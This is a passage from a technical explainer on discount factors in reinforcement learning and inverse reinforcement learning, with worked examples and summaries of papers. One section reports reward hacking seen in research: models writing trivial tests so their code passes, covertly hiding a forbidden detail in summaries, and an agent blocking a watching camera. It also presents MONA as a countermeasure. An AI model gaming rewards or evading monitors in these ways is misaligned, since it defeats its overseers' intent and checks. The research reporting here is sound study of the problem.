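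One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would train the same model on AppWorld with either a per-token or a per-turn discount, set so that a solution of typical length keeps 99%, 90%, 50% or 20% of its reward. They would run each setting with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, on equal amounts of sampled text. AppWorld has a reference solution for every task, so they could report success separately for tasks that need few steps and tasks that need many.

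If the only problem was that γ was too low, the losses on long tasks should disappear as the retained share approaches 100%. If they persist only when the program divides by the standard deviation, the training algorithm is the cause. If a discount per token does less harm than an equally strong one per turn, the unit matters independently of the discount's strength.

Until someone runs such a test, γ = 1 is the safer default for long tasks in which only success counts. If tokens cost money or users dislike waiting, a discount can be part of the task, and its size should reflect how much each extra token matters. Someone who sets γ = 0.9999 per token accepts losing about one correct answer in a hundred to save 100 tokens on each of the others.

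### Short horizons as a safety measure

A short horizon can also keep a model from learning plans that its designers don't want, such as plans for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Baronio and colleagues had to block several such tricks, including copying the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. They could write rules against tricks they recognized, but a trick spread over several steps may be harder to spot because each step can look harmless.

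Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to remove the incentive for such plans. Training optimizes each step only for the reward for that step, as if γ were 0 between steps. To keep the model useful, an overseer adds a reward for how promising the step looks for the future. The overseer can look far ahead, but the model gains nothing from later consequences that the overseer didn't foresee and approve.

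In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and it earns a reward if the program passes. Suppose programs pass 60% of the time with thorough tests and always pass with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later pass, so it favors trivial tests, which have an expected reward of 1 rather than 0.6. If an overseer rates thorough tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.2, MONA favors thorough tests, even if the overseer has never considered that the model could write trivial tests to make passing easier.

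These numbers are invented, but the experiment had the same result. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this. In a second experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without a sensitive detail and then decide on them from the summaries. Ordinary training taught it to covertly include the detail in the summary, while MONA did not. In the third, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

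The main drawback of MONA is that the model can't learn a good long-term plan from its results if the overseer doesn't see the plan's merit in advance. An undiscounted learner might discover by trial that an odd-looking first move wins, but MONA would never reinforce that move. MONA also relies on the overseer to judge every step, which takes more work than checking a final answer. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out before rating a step, the model again has an incentive to plan a trick.

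MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step, so what counts as a step matters here too. The overseer can inspect everything the model optimizes together when a step is one short response, but if a step is a whole 50-turn session, the model can learn a trick that spans all 50 turns. The experiments used two-step language tasks and a small grid world, so they don't show how much performance the method would lose on tasks as long as AppWorld's.

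## How rewards are inferred from behaviour when the discount factor is known

In the cases described so far, someone has had to supply the rewards, even if only as an overseer's ratings. That can be hard even for tasks people do well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where drivers trade off speed, following distance, lane choice and much else. Few drivers could assign a numerical weight to each of these, but any of them could show a program how they drive.

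Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behavior of a person or system, called the demonstrator. An IRL algorithm takes this behavior as input, along with the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor γ and, if there is a deadline, the horizon H. It then searches for rewards under which the demonstrator's behavior has the highest value, or close to it.

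Many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that these rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment. An inverse reinforcement learning method therefore needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Rewards that make the behavior optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell work out which rewards make a demonstrator's policy optimal. Suppose the rewards depend only on the state and form a vector R. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and P_a the matrix for taking action a in every state.

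As before, the policy's values are V = (I − γP_π)^(−1) R. The policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would raise its value. Every action in a state collects the same reward now, so only the expected value of the next state matters, and P_π V must be at least P_a V in every state. Substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

For example, a robot in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, can move one square toward C or stay where it is. It always moves, and once it reaches C it remains there. At γ = 0.9, the values are

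V(A) = R_A + 0.9R_B + 8.1R_C, V(B) = R_B + 9R_C, V(C) = 10R_C

Moving is at least as good as staying if V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(C) ≥ V(B), which means

R_A ≤ 0.1R_B + 0.9R_C and R_B ≤ R_C

A reward of 1 at C and 0 elsewhere meets both conditions. Rewards of 0.8 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C also meet them, because a robot with a high discount factor will cross an unrewarded square to earn slightly more on every later step. At γ = 0.5, the first condition becomes R_A ≤ 0.5R_B + 0.5R_C, and the second set of rewards fails it because 0.8 is greater than 0.5.

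A reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with the observed behaviour at any γ, as is any other constant reward, because all policies are then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore look for rewards that make the demonstrator's action clearly better than the next-best one. They maximize the difference in expected next-state value between the two actions, summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favors rewards in only a few states, and a limit on the size of each reward keeps the answer finite. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that linear programming can solve this problem efficiently.

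In the corridor, the differences add up to 1.9R_C − 0.9R_B − R_A. If no reward can exceed 1 in absolute value, the best choice depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | R_A | R_B | R_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot goes to C under each of the first three sets of rewards. If someone closed a door between B and C, it would still go to B under the rewards for λ between 0.9 and 1, but it would have no reason to move under the others.

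Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, show how to calculate the limit on λ above which the inferred reward is zero everywhere. They suggest searching for a value just below this limit, to get the simplest rewards that still explain some of the behaviour. In the corridor the limit is 1 + γ, so λ = 1.6 gives a reward at C when γ = 0.9 but no reward when γ = 0.5.

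On a 16 × 16 grid, Zhu and colleagues recovered rewards with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale. The optimal policy under these rewards agreed with the demonstrator's in 94% of states. The other 6% are probably ties, since Ng and Russell's condition allows another action to be as good as the demonstrator's. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one exactly when the inequalities are strict.

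Ties are risky when the program estimates the transition probabilities, because a small error can make the wrong action look better. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier methods did not guarantee that rewards inferred from data would make the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true probabilities.

Rewards that depend only on the state also can't explain some sensible behavior. In the café, the usual policy is to serve from a clean machine and descale a clogged one. Serving from a clean machine risks a clog and descaling doesn't, so serving is optimal only if the clogged state has at least as high a value as the clean state. Descaling a clogged machine is optimal only if the clean state has at least as high a value as the clogged state. The two values must therefore be equal, which requires the reward to be the same in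 both states.

If rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, many more reward functions fit the behaviour. Suppose descaling earns 0 and serving from a clean machine earns a positive amount. At γ = 0.9, the usual policy is optimal as long as serving from a clogged machine earns at most 62% as much as serving from a clean one, a range that includes the true figure of 25%.

### Matching discounted feature counts

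Abbeel and Ng have a more modest goal, which is to perform about as well as the demonstrator without necessarily finding the true rewards. They describe each state by k features between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s), where the absolute values of the unknown weights w add up to at most 1. The discounted feature counts of a policy are

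μ(π) = E[ Σ from t = 0 to ∞ of γ^t φ(s_t) ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the policy's value is w · μ(π). If each state has its own feature, the feature counts are the discounted visit counts N(s) defined earlier.

If a learner's counts are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights w are. This is because the difference in value is w · (μ(π) − μ_E), where μ(π) and μ_E are the learner's and demonstrator's count vectors. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which here are at most 1 for w and ε for the difference in counts.

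In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a demonstrator that starts at A has counts of 1, 0.9 and 8.1 for the three squares. A learner that waits one step before moving has counts of 1.9, 0.81 and 7.29. The distance between the two sets of counts is 1.21, so the learner's return can't be more than 1.21 below the demonstrator's under any allowed weights. If C has a reward of 1 and the other squares have none, the learner's return is 0.81 lower.

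Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε. If a learner picks one of these policies at random before each run, with suitable probabilities, its counts are within ε of the demonstrator's. The final weights may still be quite different from the true ones.

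The program has to estimate the demonstrator's counts from recordings. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the program to come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability 1 − δ. For 64 features, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations at γ = 0.9 and 10 million at γ = 0.99. As with Monte Carlo evaluation, this increase disappears if the allowed error grows in proportion to the largest possible value.

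### Where the recordings stop

Feature counts are defined over an infinite horizon, but recordings are finite, so Abbeel and Ng cut the recordings off after H = log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ steps. This changes each count by at most ε. At γ = 0.99, keeping the error within 0.1 requires 688 steps.

The error can fall mostly on the states that matter most to the demonstrator. If the corridor recordings stop after 10 steps at γ = 0.9, the counts for A and B are still correct, but the count for C drops from 8.1 to 4.61. If the program compares these counts with those for its own policies over an endless future, the demonstrator's own policy is 3.49 away from the recorded counts, while a policy of waiting at A for two steps before moving is 2.60 away. The program would therefore choose the slower policy over the demonstrator's.

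Cutting off the program's own counts at the same step removes this bias, but the comparison then ignores everything after that step. If the task itself ends after 10 steps, the recorded counts are complete, and the learner should plan for the same deadline.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Zhu and colleagues note that if a demonstrator's actions are too inconsistent, the search for rewards that make them optimal is likely to return zero everywhere. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead assumes that a demonstrator usually does well but sometimes chooses worse actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a path as proportional to

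(product of the path's transition probabilities) × exp( Σ r_t )

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning sums the rewards along a path without discounting, so a reward counts equally wherever it falls on the path. The method is named for choosing the most random, or highest-entropy, distribution over paths that still matches the demonstrator's feature counts.

Scoring whole paths causes a problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 2 and a risky one earns 4 or 0 with equal probability. The safe path has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, and the two risky paths have a total weight of ½e⁴ + ½ ≈ 27.8. The formula predicts that the demonstrator takes the risk 79% of the time, although both actions earn 2 on average. An observer who used it and saw someone choose each action half the time would wrongly infer that the safe one earns 3.3.

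Ziebart's causal version, from 2010, corrects this by averaging over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. With a deadline, it works backwards from V_H = 0:

V_t(s) = log Σ over a of exp( r(s, a) + γ E[ V_(t+1)(s′) | s, a ] )

The demonstrator chooses action a with probability exp( r(s, a) + γ E[V_(t+1)(s′)] − V_t(s) ). In the example, this gives each action a probability of ½. If transitions are deterministic and γ = 1, the causal version gives the same probabilities as the path formula, because exp V_t(s) is then the total weight of all paths that continue from s.

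In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the causal version for endless tasks. It matches discounted feature counts while maximizing the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, which is also discounted by γ^t. Equal differences in value then lead to equal choice probabilities at every step. Discounting only the rewards in the path formula would instead make the demonstrator's choices more random over time. At γ = 0.9, a demonstrator facing a last choice between rewards of 2 and 0 would pick the 2 with probability 0.88 at step 0 but only 0.56 at step 20.

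### What the behavior leaves open

Even if the program knows γ and the exact probability of every action, it can't fully determine the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, which gives each state a number, the following rewards produce exactly the observed probabilities π(a|s) under the causal model:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s, a ]

The function v is then the demonstrator's value function, and the observer can choose it freely. With v = 0, the rewards are log π(a|s), and the demonstrator appears to care only about the current step.

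An extra assumption can determine v. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Because γ is below 1, the equation for v then has a unique bounded solution.

Suppose a barista serves 90% of the time when the machine is clean, descales it 80% of the time when it is clogged, and gets a reward of 0 for descaling. At γ = 0.9, the reward for serving must be 3.13 when the machine is clean and 0.49 when it is clogged. If we had assumed γ = 0.5, the same behavior would imply rewards of 2.72 and −0.35, so serving from a clogged machine would seem to earn less than descaling it.

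### When the demonstrator has a deadline

Suppose the corridor robot follows the causal model with a deadline, γ = 1 and a reward of 1 at C only. At A, it moves with probability 0.50 when two steps remain, 0.65 with three and 0.76 with four. An observer who pooled these choices could mistake a short deadline for a weak preference for C.

In this example, the path formula gives the same probabilities as the causal model, and the robot tends to leave A even though neither A nor B has a reward. Its choices therefore depend on later rewards, whereas Cao and colleagues suggest that the path formula implicitly assumes a short-sighted demonstrator, whose choices depend only on immediate rewards. The robot's choices would be short-sighted only if the paths ahead had the same total weight from every state.

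An observer who knows how much time is left can learn about the rewards from changes in the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot now always acts optimally, without a discount, and the rewards are 1 at C, 0 at B and an unknown x at A. With n steps left at A, moving at once earns x + n − 2, while staying earns nx. Moving is better when x is below (n − 2)/(n − 1). If the robot moves with seven steps left but stays with five left, x must be between 0.75 and 0.83. With no deadline and γ = 0.9, an observer who saw the robot move would learn only that x is at most 0.9.

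Zhu and colleagues propose splitting inconsistent demonstrations into stretches and inferring separate rewards for each. This suits their example of a simulated snake chasing a reward that reappears elsewhere whenever the snake reaches it. In the corridor, the same method would infer that the robot's goals had changed when only the time left had changed.

### How researchers choose γ and H

Yao and colleagues report that IRL researchers often set γ from knowledge of the task and then infer the rewards with γ fixed. Abbeel and Ng say they chose 0.99 for an experiment on a 128 × 128 grid because the effective horizon, 100 steps, is then about the size of the grid. This choice is sensible for letting the program plan across the grid, but it isn't evidence of how a human demonstrator would weigh future rewards.

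Work from 2025 also gives mathematical reasons for keeping γ below 1. Zhu and colleagues need this so that the matrix I − γP_π has an inverse, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* needs it for a contraction. These reasons apply equally to 0.5 and 0.999, so they can't justify a particular value. The restriction is unnecessary when a task has a deadline. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) cover tasks with a discount, a deadline or both, and they describe maximum causal entropy IRL as the most popular form of IRL at the time.

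The choice would matter a great deal for a language model. When each step adds one token, the current state and the token fully determine the next state. If γ = 1 and v is 0 once the answer ends, the v terms in Cao and colleagues' formula therefore cancel from one token to the next. The total reward of an answer is then the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The behavior determines the differences in total reward between answers to the same prompt, but not how each answer's reward is divided among its tokens.

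An observer who assumed a discount would conclude that later tokens hardly matter. If two answers differ only in their 500th token, and the demonstrator is 100 times as likely to choose one as the other, their inferred returns differ by 4.6 at γ = 1 but by only 0.03 at γ = 0.99.

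## Whether the demonstrator's discount factor can be recovered

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor γ can still explain a demonstrator's behavior by inferring different rewards. Suppose someone takes one reward now instead of another that would arrive four steps later. This implies only that they value the later reward at most 1/γ^4 times as much as the earlier one, which is about 1.5 times at γ = 0.9 and 16 times at γ = 0.5. The person could be patient and care little for the later reward, or be impatient and value it highly.

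### What economists found first

Economists encountered this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few options and each option's reward includes a random part that the economist can't see. A classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of a manager who decided when to replace bus engines. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the choice probabilities have the same form as in causal maximum-entropy IRL, so results from one field apply to the other.

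In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices alone provide no information about γ in these models. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) restates their result that, once the economist fixes the rewards of one reference action, every γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1 has exactly one set of rewards that explains the observed choice probabilities. Many economists therefore assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

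The barista from the previous section, who serves 90% of the time from a clean machine and descales a clogged one 80% of the time, shows how this happens. If descaling earns 0, the rewards that fit are

Serving from a clean machine: 2.20 + 1.04γ

Serving from a clogged machine: −1.39 + 2.08γ

Each γ gives a different pair of rewards, and every pair reproduces the barista's choices exactly. Watching for longer would only measure the 90% and 80% more precisely.

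The observer has to know something about the rewards to find γ. Abbring and Daljord study exclusion restrictions, in which the economist assumes that two situations offer the same immediate reward but different futures. If people behave differently in the two situations, the difference in futures must be the cause.

One example is Medicare drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and 100% from there to $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same at a total of $1,000 as at $2,400, but at $2,400 the higher price is closer. Patients who look ahead cut back before the price rises, while those who ignore the future cut back only once it does. Comparing patients at the two totals is misleading if those at $2,400 are sicker and need their drugs more.

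An exclusion restriction narrows γ down, but not always to one value. In Abbring and Daljord's example with three states and two actions, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The change in behavior depends on γ times a difference in future value that itself depends on γ, so a low γ with a large difference can have the same effect as a high γ with a small one.

The solution for γ is unique if one action resets the situation, as descaling does for the espresso machine. In the café, serving from a clean machine earns 3.58 − 1.04γ more than serving from a clogged one. If the owner knows that the difference is 2.65, γ must be 0.9. If she believes there is no difference, γ would have to be about 3.4, which is impossible, so either her belief or the model is wrong. These amounts are in units of the random part of the reward, not dollars, so in practice it is easier to defend assuming that two rewards are equal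 than assuming that they differ by a known amount.

### Potential-based shaping

Knowing γ would still leave the observer free to choose the function v in Cao and colleagues' formula. Reinforcement learning researchers know this freedom as potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over H steps, the discounted additions come to

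Σ from t = 0 to H − 1 of γ^t [γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

The potentials of all the states between s_0 and s_H cancel. In an endless task with γ below 1, γ^H Φ(s_H) shrinks to zero as H grows. That leaves −Φ(s_0), which is the same for every policy, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

The corridor robot from the previous section receives a reward of 1 per step at C, with γ = 0.9. If A has a potential of 10 and the other squares have a potential of 0, the return from moving at once falls from 8.1 to −1.9, and the return from staying at A forever falls from 0 to −10. Moving is better by 8.1 with or without the potential.

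With a deadline, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) remains and favors policies that end in a state with a high potential. At H = 5, under the original rewards, moving at once returns 2.20 and staying at A returns 0. Shaping adds 0.9^5 × 10 = 5.90 to the return from staying, so the robot now stays. To avoid this, the designer can set the potential to 0 in every state at the deadline.

The function v is a potential with its sign reversed. Cao and colleagues show that if γ and the transition probabilities are known and the demonstrator follows the causal model, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the rewards. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, other changes to the rewards can also fit the behavior, because the observer sees only which action is best, not by how much.

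### What happens when the assumed γ is wrong

Shaping is harmless only if the planner uses the same γ as the shaping term. A planner with a different discount factor γ′ in effect receives an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) on every step. If the corridor robot plans with γ′ = 0.5 but its rewards were shaped with γ = 0.9, staying at A forever is worth −2 and moving at once is worth −9.5, so it stays. Under the original rewards, it would move with either discount factor. An observer who saw the robot act only at γ = 0.9 could not tell the original rewards from the shaped ones.

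The same kind of extra reward appears when an IRL program assumes the wrong γ. Let γ* be the demonstrator's true discount factor and V*(s′) the demonstrator's value at the next state. Yao and colleagues show that a program that assumes γ can explain the behavior perfectly by changing the reward for arriving at s′ from r(s′) to

r(s′) + (γ* − γ)V*(s′)

If the assumed γ is too low, the program mistakes the demonstrator's patience for a liking for states that lead to later rewards.

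Suppose the corridor robot has γ* = 0.9 and earns 1 for every step that ends on C. The values of A, B and C are then 9, 10 and 10. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 infers rewards of 3.6, 4 and 5 for steps that end on A, B and C. These are the true rewards of 0, 0 and 1 plus 0.4 times the values. Both sets of rewards explain everything the robot does in this corridor.

Now someone locks the door between B and C but lets the robot jump from A, which takes it to C one time in ten and otherwise leaves it at A. Going to B now earns nothing, so the robot should keep jumping, which is worth 5.26. Under the inferred rewards and γ = 0.5, going to B is worth 8 and jumping is worth 7.71, so the observer would wrongly expect the robot to go to B. Another robot programmed with these rewards would wait at B forever.

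*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if reward shaping doesn't change the behavior the program expects of a demonstrator, any error in γ can lead the program to infer a reward whose best policy is wrong. The only exceptions are trivial tasks, such as those in which actions don't affect the next state.

This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how much harm an error does. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 in γ changes an inferred reward by at most about 0.01 when γ* = 0.9, because no value exceeds 10. When γ* = 0.999, values can reach 1,000, so the same error can change a reward by 1, as much as the largest true reward. The harm is often smaller because only differences between states matter, but errors in γ can do more harm when the demonstrator plans far ahead.

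### Two demonstrators with known discount factors

A second demonstrator with the same rewards but a different discount factor can remove the ambiguity. If both follow the causal model, the formula from the previous section holds for each of them, with a separate γ and v. Subtracting one formula from the other eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation for each pair of state and action, where the unknowns are the two demonstrators' values in every state. Cao and colleagues prove that if these equations determine the values up to the shift caused by adding a constant to the reward, then the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. This condition requires the actions to affect the next state in enough different ways.

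The café meets this condition with any two different discount factors, but the two-loop task doesn't, so two known discount factors are not always enough. The two-loop task has nine states and therefore 18 unknown values, but it gives only ten equations because just one state offers a choice.

The discount factors also need to be far enough apart. In the café, the difference in value between a clean and a clogged machine equals a combination of measured log-probabilities divided by γ_1 − γ_2. The observer divides by 0.4 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 0.01 if they are 0.9 and 0.89, so the same measurement errors shift the calculated difference in value about 40 times as much.

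A change in the environment can substitute for a second discount factor. For example, the observer could watch the same barista use a new machine that clogs less often. The observer still has to know γ, and the barista's rewards must stay the same.

### What a deadline reveals

Behavior near a deadline can also provide the missing information. Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose rewards don't change over time, with a known γ and a known terminal reward. The observed policy determines the rewards up to a constant under two conditions. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state in exactly N − 1 steps, where N is the horizon, and its possible action sequences must produce as many independent sets of discounted visit counts as there are states.

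When actions have deterministic outcomes, these conditions can be easy to check. If the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, any horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough. The corridor robot can stay at A and can reach C in two steps, so H = 3 is enough.

With one more assumption about the rewards, a deadline can also reveal γ. Suppose a barista follows the causal model with the café's original rewards, 4 or 1 for serving and 0 for descaling. In the last hour, the choices depend only on the immediate rewards, and the barista serves from a clogged machine 73% of the time. An hour earlier, the rate is still 73% if γ = 0, but it is 41% if γ = 0.5 and 19% if γ = 0.9, because a higher γ gives more weight to the last hour, when a clean machine earns more.

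An observer could therefore infer the serving rewards from the last hour and γ from the hour before. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of cellphone plans that used the same argument. In the café, the argument requires that the serving rewards are the same in both hours, that descaling earns the same reward in both states, and that the barista doesn't care about the machine after closing. If the barista wanted to leave a clean machine for a colleague, the observer would need to know how much that mattered to the barista.

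### Several demonstrators with unknown discount factors

Yao and colleagues consider demonstrators who share a reward function but each have their own unknown discount factor. The paper develops two algorithms to infer the reward function and the discount factors together, one for demonstrators who always act optimally and one for those who follow the causal model.

For optimal demonstrators, one approach is to extend Ng and Russell's linear program to all of them and optimize over the discount factors as well. In a small test task, this gave discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 to three demonstrators who behaved differently. With the same rewards and the same γ, the last two would have no reason to behave differently unless both policies were equally good. Yao and colleagues' algorithm instead tries many sets of discount factors. For each set, it finds the states where a demonstrator's action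 can be strictly better than another action, then picks the rewards that maximize the smallest of these advantages minus Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards.

For demonstrators who follow the causal model, choosing the rewards and discount factors that maximize the usual formula for the likelihood of the observed actions is unreliable, because the formula multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t. Log-probabilities are negative, so lowering γ can improve the score by giving later actions less weight, without predicting them any better. Yao and colleagues' algorithm instead checks, for each set of discount factors, whether a single reward function can match every demonstrator's discounted feature counts. Among the sets that pass, it selects the one with the most random behavior, measured by discounted entropy.

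They tested both algorithms on three small simulated tasks with three demonstrators each. In the "toy" task, the agent can go straight to a reward of 10 or try to collect 6 or 7 on the way. In the "big-small" task, it chooses between a nearby reward of 2 and a distant reward of 20. In the "cliff" task, a reward of 20 lies near a dangerous edge.

When the demonstrators' exact policies were known, three demonstrators were enough to identify the discount factors. Yao and colleagues tried every combination in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed a single reward function to explain all three policies. With two demonstrators in the toy task, every pair of different discount factors could explain both policies, each pair with its own reward function. About 40% of these reward functions transferred badly when the transition probabilities and discount factor changed, losing more than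 half of the achievable value on average.

The algorithm for the causal model was less accurate than this analysis might suggest:

| Task | True discount factors | Inferred discount factors | Average share of value lost in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% |
| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4% |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% |

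(For the lowest true value in the big-small task, the paper gives 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

The inferred discount factors are in the right order, but eight of the nine are too high and none is too low. This is probably because the algorithm requires feature counts to match only approximately, so several sets of discount factors pass, and it then selects the set with the highest discounted entropy, which increases with γ. The order could still show which demonstrator is the most patient, but the values are not reliable measurements of patience.

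The algorithm for optimal demonstrators also recovered the order, and its rewards lost less than 4% of the value on average in every task. It can't be expected to recover exact discount factors, because an optimal policy usually stays the same over a range of γ. In the toy task, the same policy is best for every γ between about 0.43 and 0.88.

All of this assumes that the demonstrators have the same rewards. Yao and colleagues give the example of intensive-care doctors who differ in how soon they take patients off a ventilator, and interpret early removal as a sign of a low discount factor. But a doctor may remove the ventilator early because they are more worried about the harm it can do. If doctors can differ in both their rewards and their discount factors, recovering each doctor's γ is as hard as it was with a single demonstrator.

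### Demonstrators who do not discount exponentially

People may not have a single γ to recover. If they discount hyperbolically, they can plan to do one thing and later prefer another. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three ways of handling this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan. A naive agent makes the best plan at each step without realizing that it may change its mind. A sophisticated agent plans around the choices it expects to make later.

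They illustrate the difference with a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising on the next step gives a reward of −16, followed by a reward of 30 one step later. With hyperbolic weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ for the three steps, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

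The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the naive agent buys it but goes home instead of exercising, and the sophisticated agent never buys it. An observer who knew the rewards but assumed exponential discounting would conclude that the resolute agent has a γ above 0.59 and the sophisticated agent a γ below 0.59, although both discount in the same way. No γ could explain the naive agent, who pays 1 for a membership it doesn't use. An observer who didn't know the rewards might wrongly conclude that the naive agent finds buying memberships rewarding.

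Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of naive and sophisticated agents leaves a version of the shaping ambiguity, even when the observer knows the demonstrator's exact discount curve and has unlimited data. Suppose the observer wants to use the inferred rewards to plan with an exponential discount factor γ. In almost every task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, some other reward function explains the behavior equally well but has a different best policy at γ. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away, relative to an immediate one. For the gym-goer this weight is 0.5, and the problem still occurs in some tasks at γ = 0.5.

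This is a serious limitation if the aim is to help people follow through on their long-term plans, because that requires planning with a different discount curve from the one behind their behavior. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman considered hyperbolic discounting in IRL in 2015, but Skalse and Abate point out that such earlier work didn't establish how much the behavior reveals about the rewards. Skalse and Abate leave the case where the observer assumes the wrong discount curve to other work.

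Economists often use a simpler model of present bias, in which rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away have weights of 1, βγ, βγ² and βγ³. If β is below 1, every future reward loses weight just because it isn't immediate. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated agents of this kind in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. With two suitable exclusion restrictions and at least three periods, the data usually narrow β and γ to a finite number of pairs.

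In practice, the product βγ is much easier to estimate than β and γ separately. Someone with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 gives the next step's reward a weight of 0.72, the same as someone with no present bias and γ = 0.72. Their weights differ only at longer delays. For a reward two steps away, they are 0.65 and 0.52. In the three-period model, second-period choices depend only on the product, so β and γ can be separated only by using first-period choices. Abbring and colleagues find in simulations that the separate estimates are imprecise. They also studied margarine purchases, but the 2025 version of the paper omits those results because the data haven't been cleared for publication.

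### What data would settle a real case

To separate the demonstrator's discount factor from their reward function, the observer needs to see choices in which the future consequences change but the immediate rewards don't. Recording more of the same behavior won't be enough. In the café, the owner could announce on randomly chosen days that a technician will clean the machine at the end of the hour. This makes descaling less useful for the next hour without changing the barista's rewards in the current one. If the days weren't chosen at random, the technician might come on busy days, when the immediate reward for serving is also higher.

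The observer can find the most informative change by inferring rewards separately for several discount factors, such as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and looking for a situation in which the resulting pairs of rewards and discount factor lead to different predictions. In the corridor, locking the door and allowing the jump would do this. A robot with γ = 0.9 and a reward only at C would keep jumping, while one with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 3.6, 4 and 5 would go to B. The robot's choice would rule out one of these explanations, though others with different rewards and discount factors might remain.

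If the demonstrator is a person, the observer should also look for present bias. One test is to offer the same pair of rewards at different delays and see whether the person's preference changes. Abbring and colleagues suggest also checking whether people choose to restrict their own future options, for example by locking away savings. An exponential discounter has no reason to do this without some other benefit, and neither does a naive present-biased agent, who doesn't expect to change plans. Choosing to lock away savings is therefore evidence of present bias that the person anticipates, but declining to do so isn't evidence against present bias.

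## Whether a shorter horizon gives better inferred rewards

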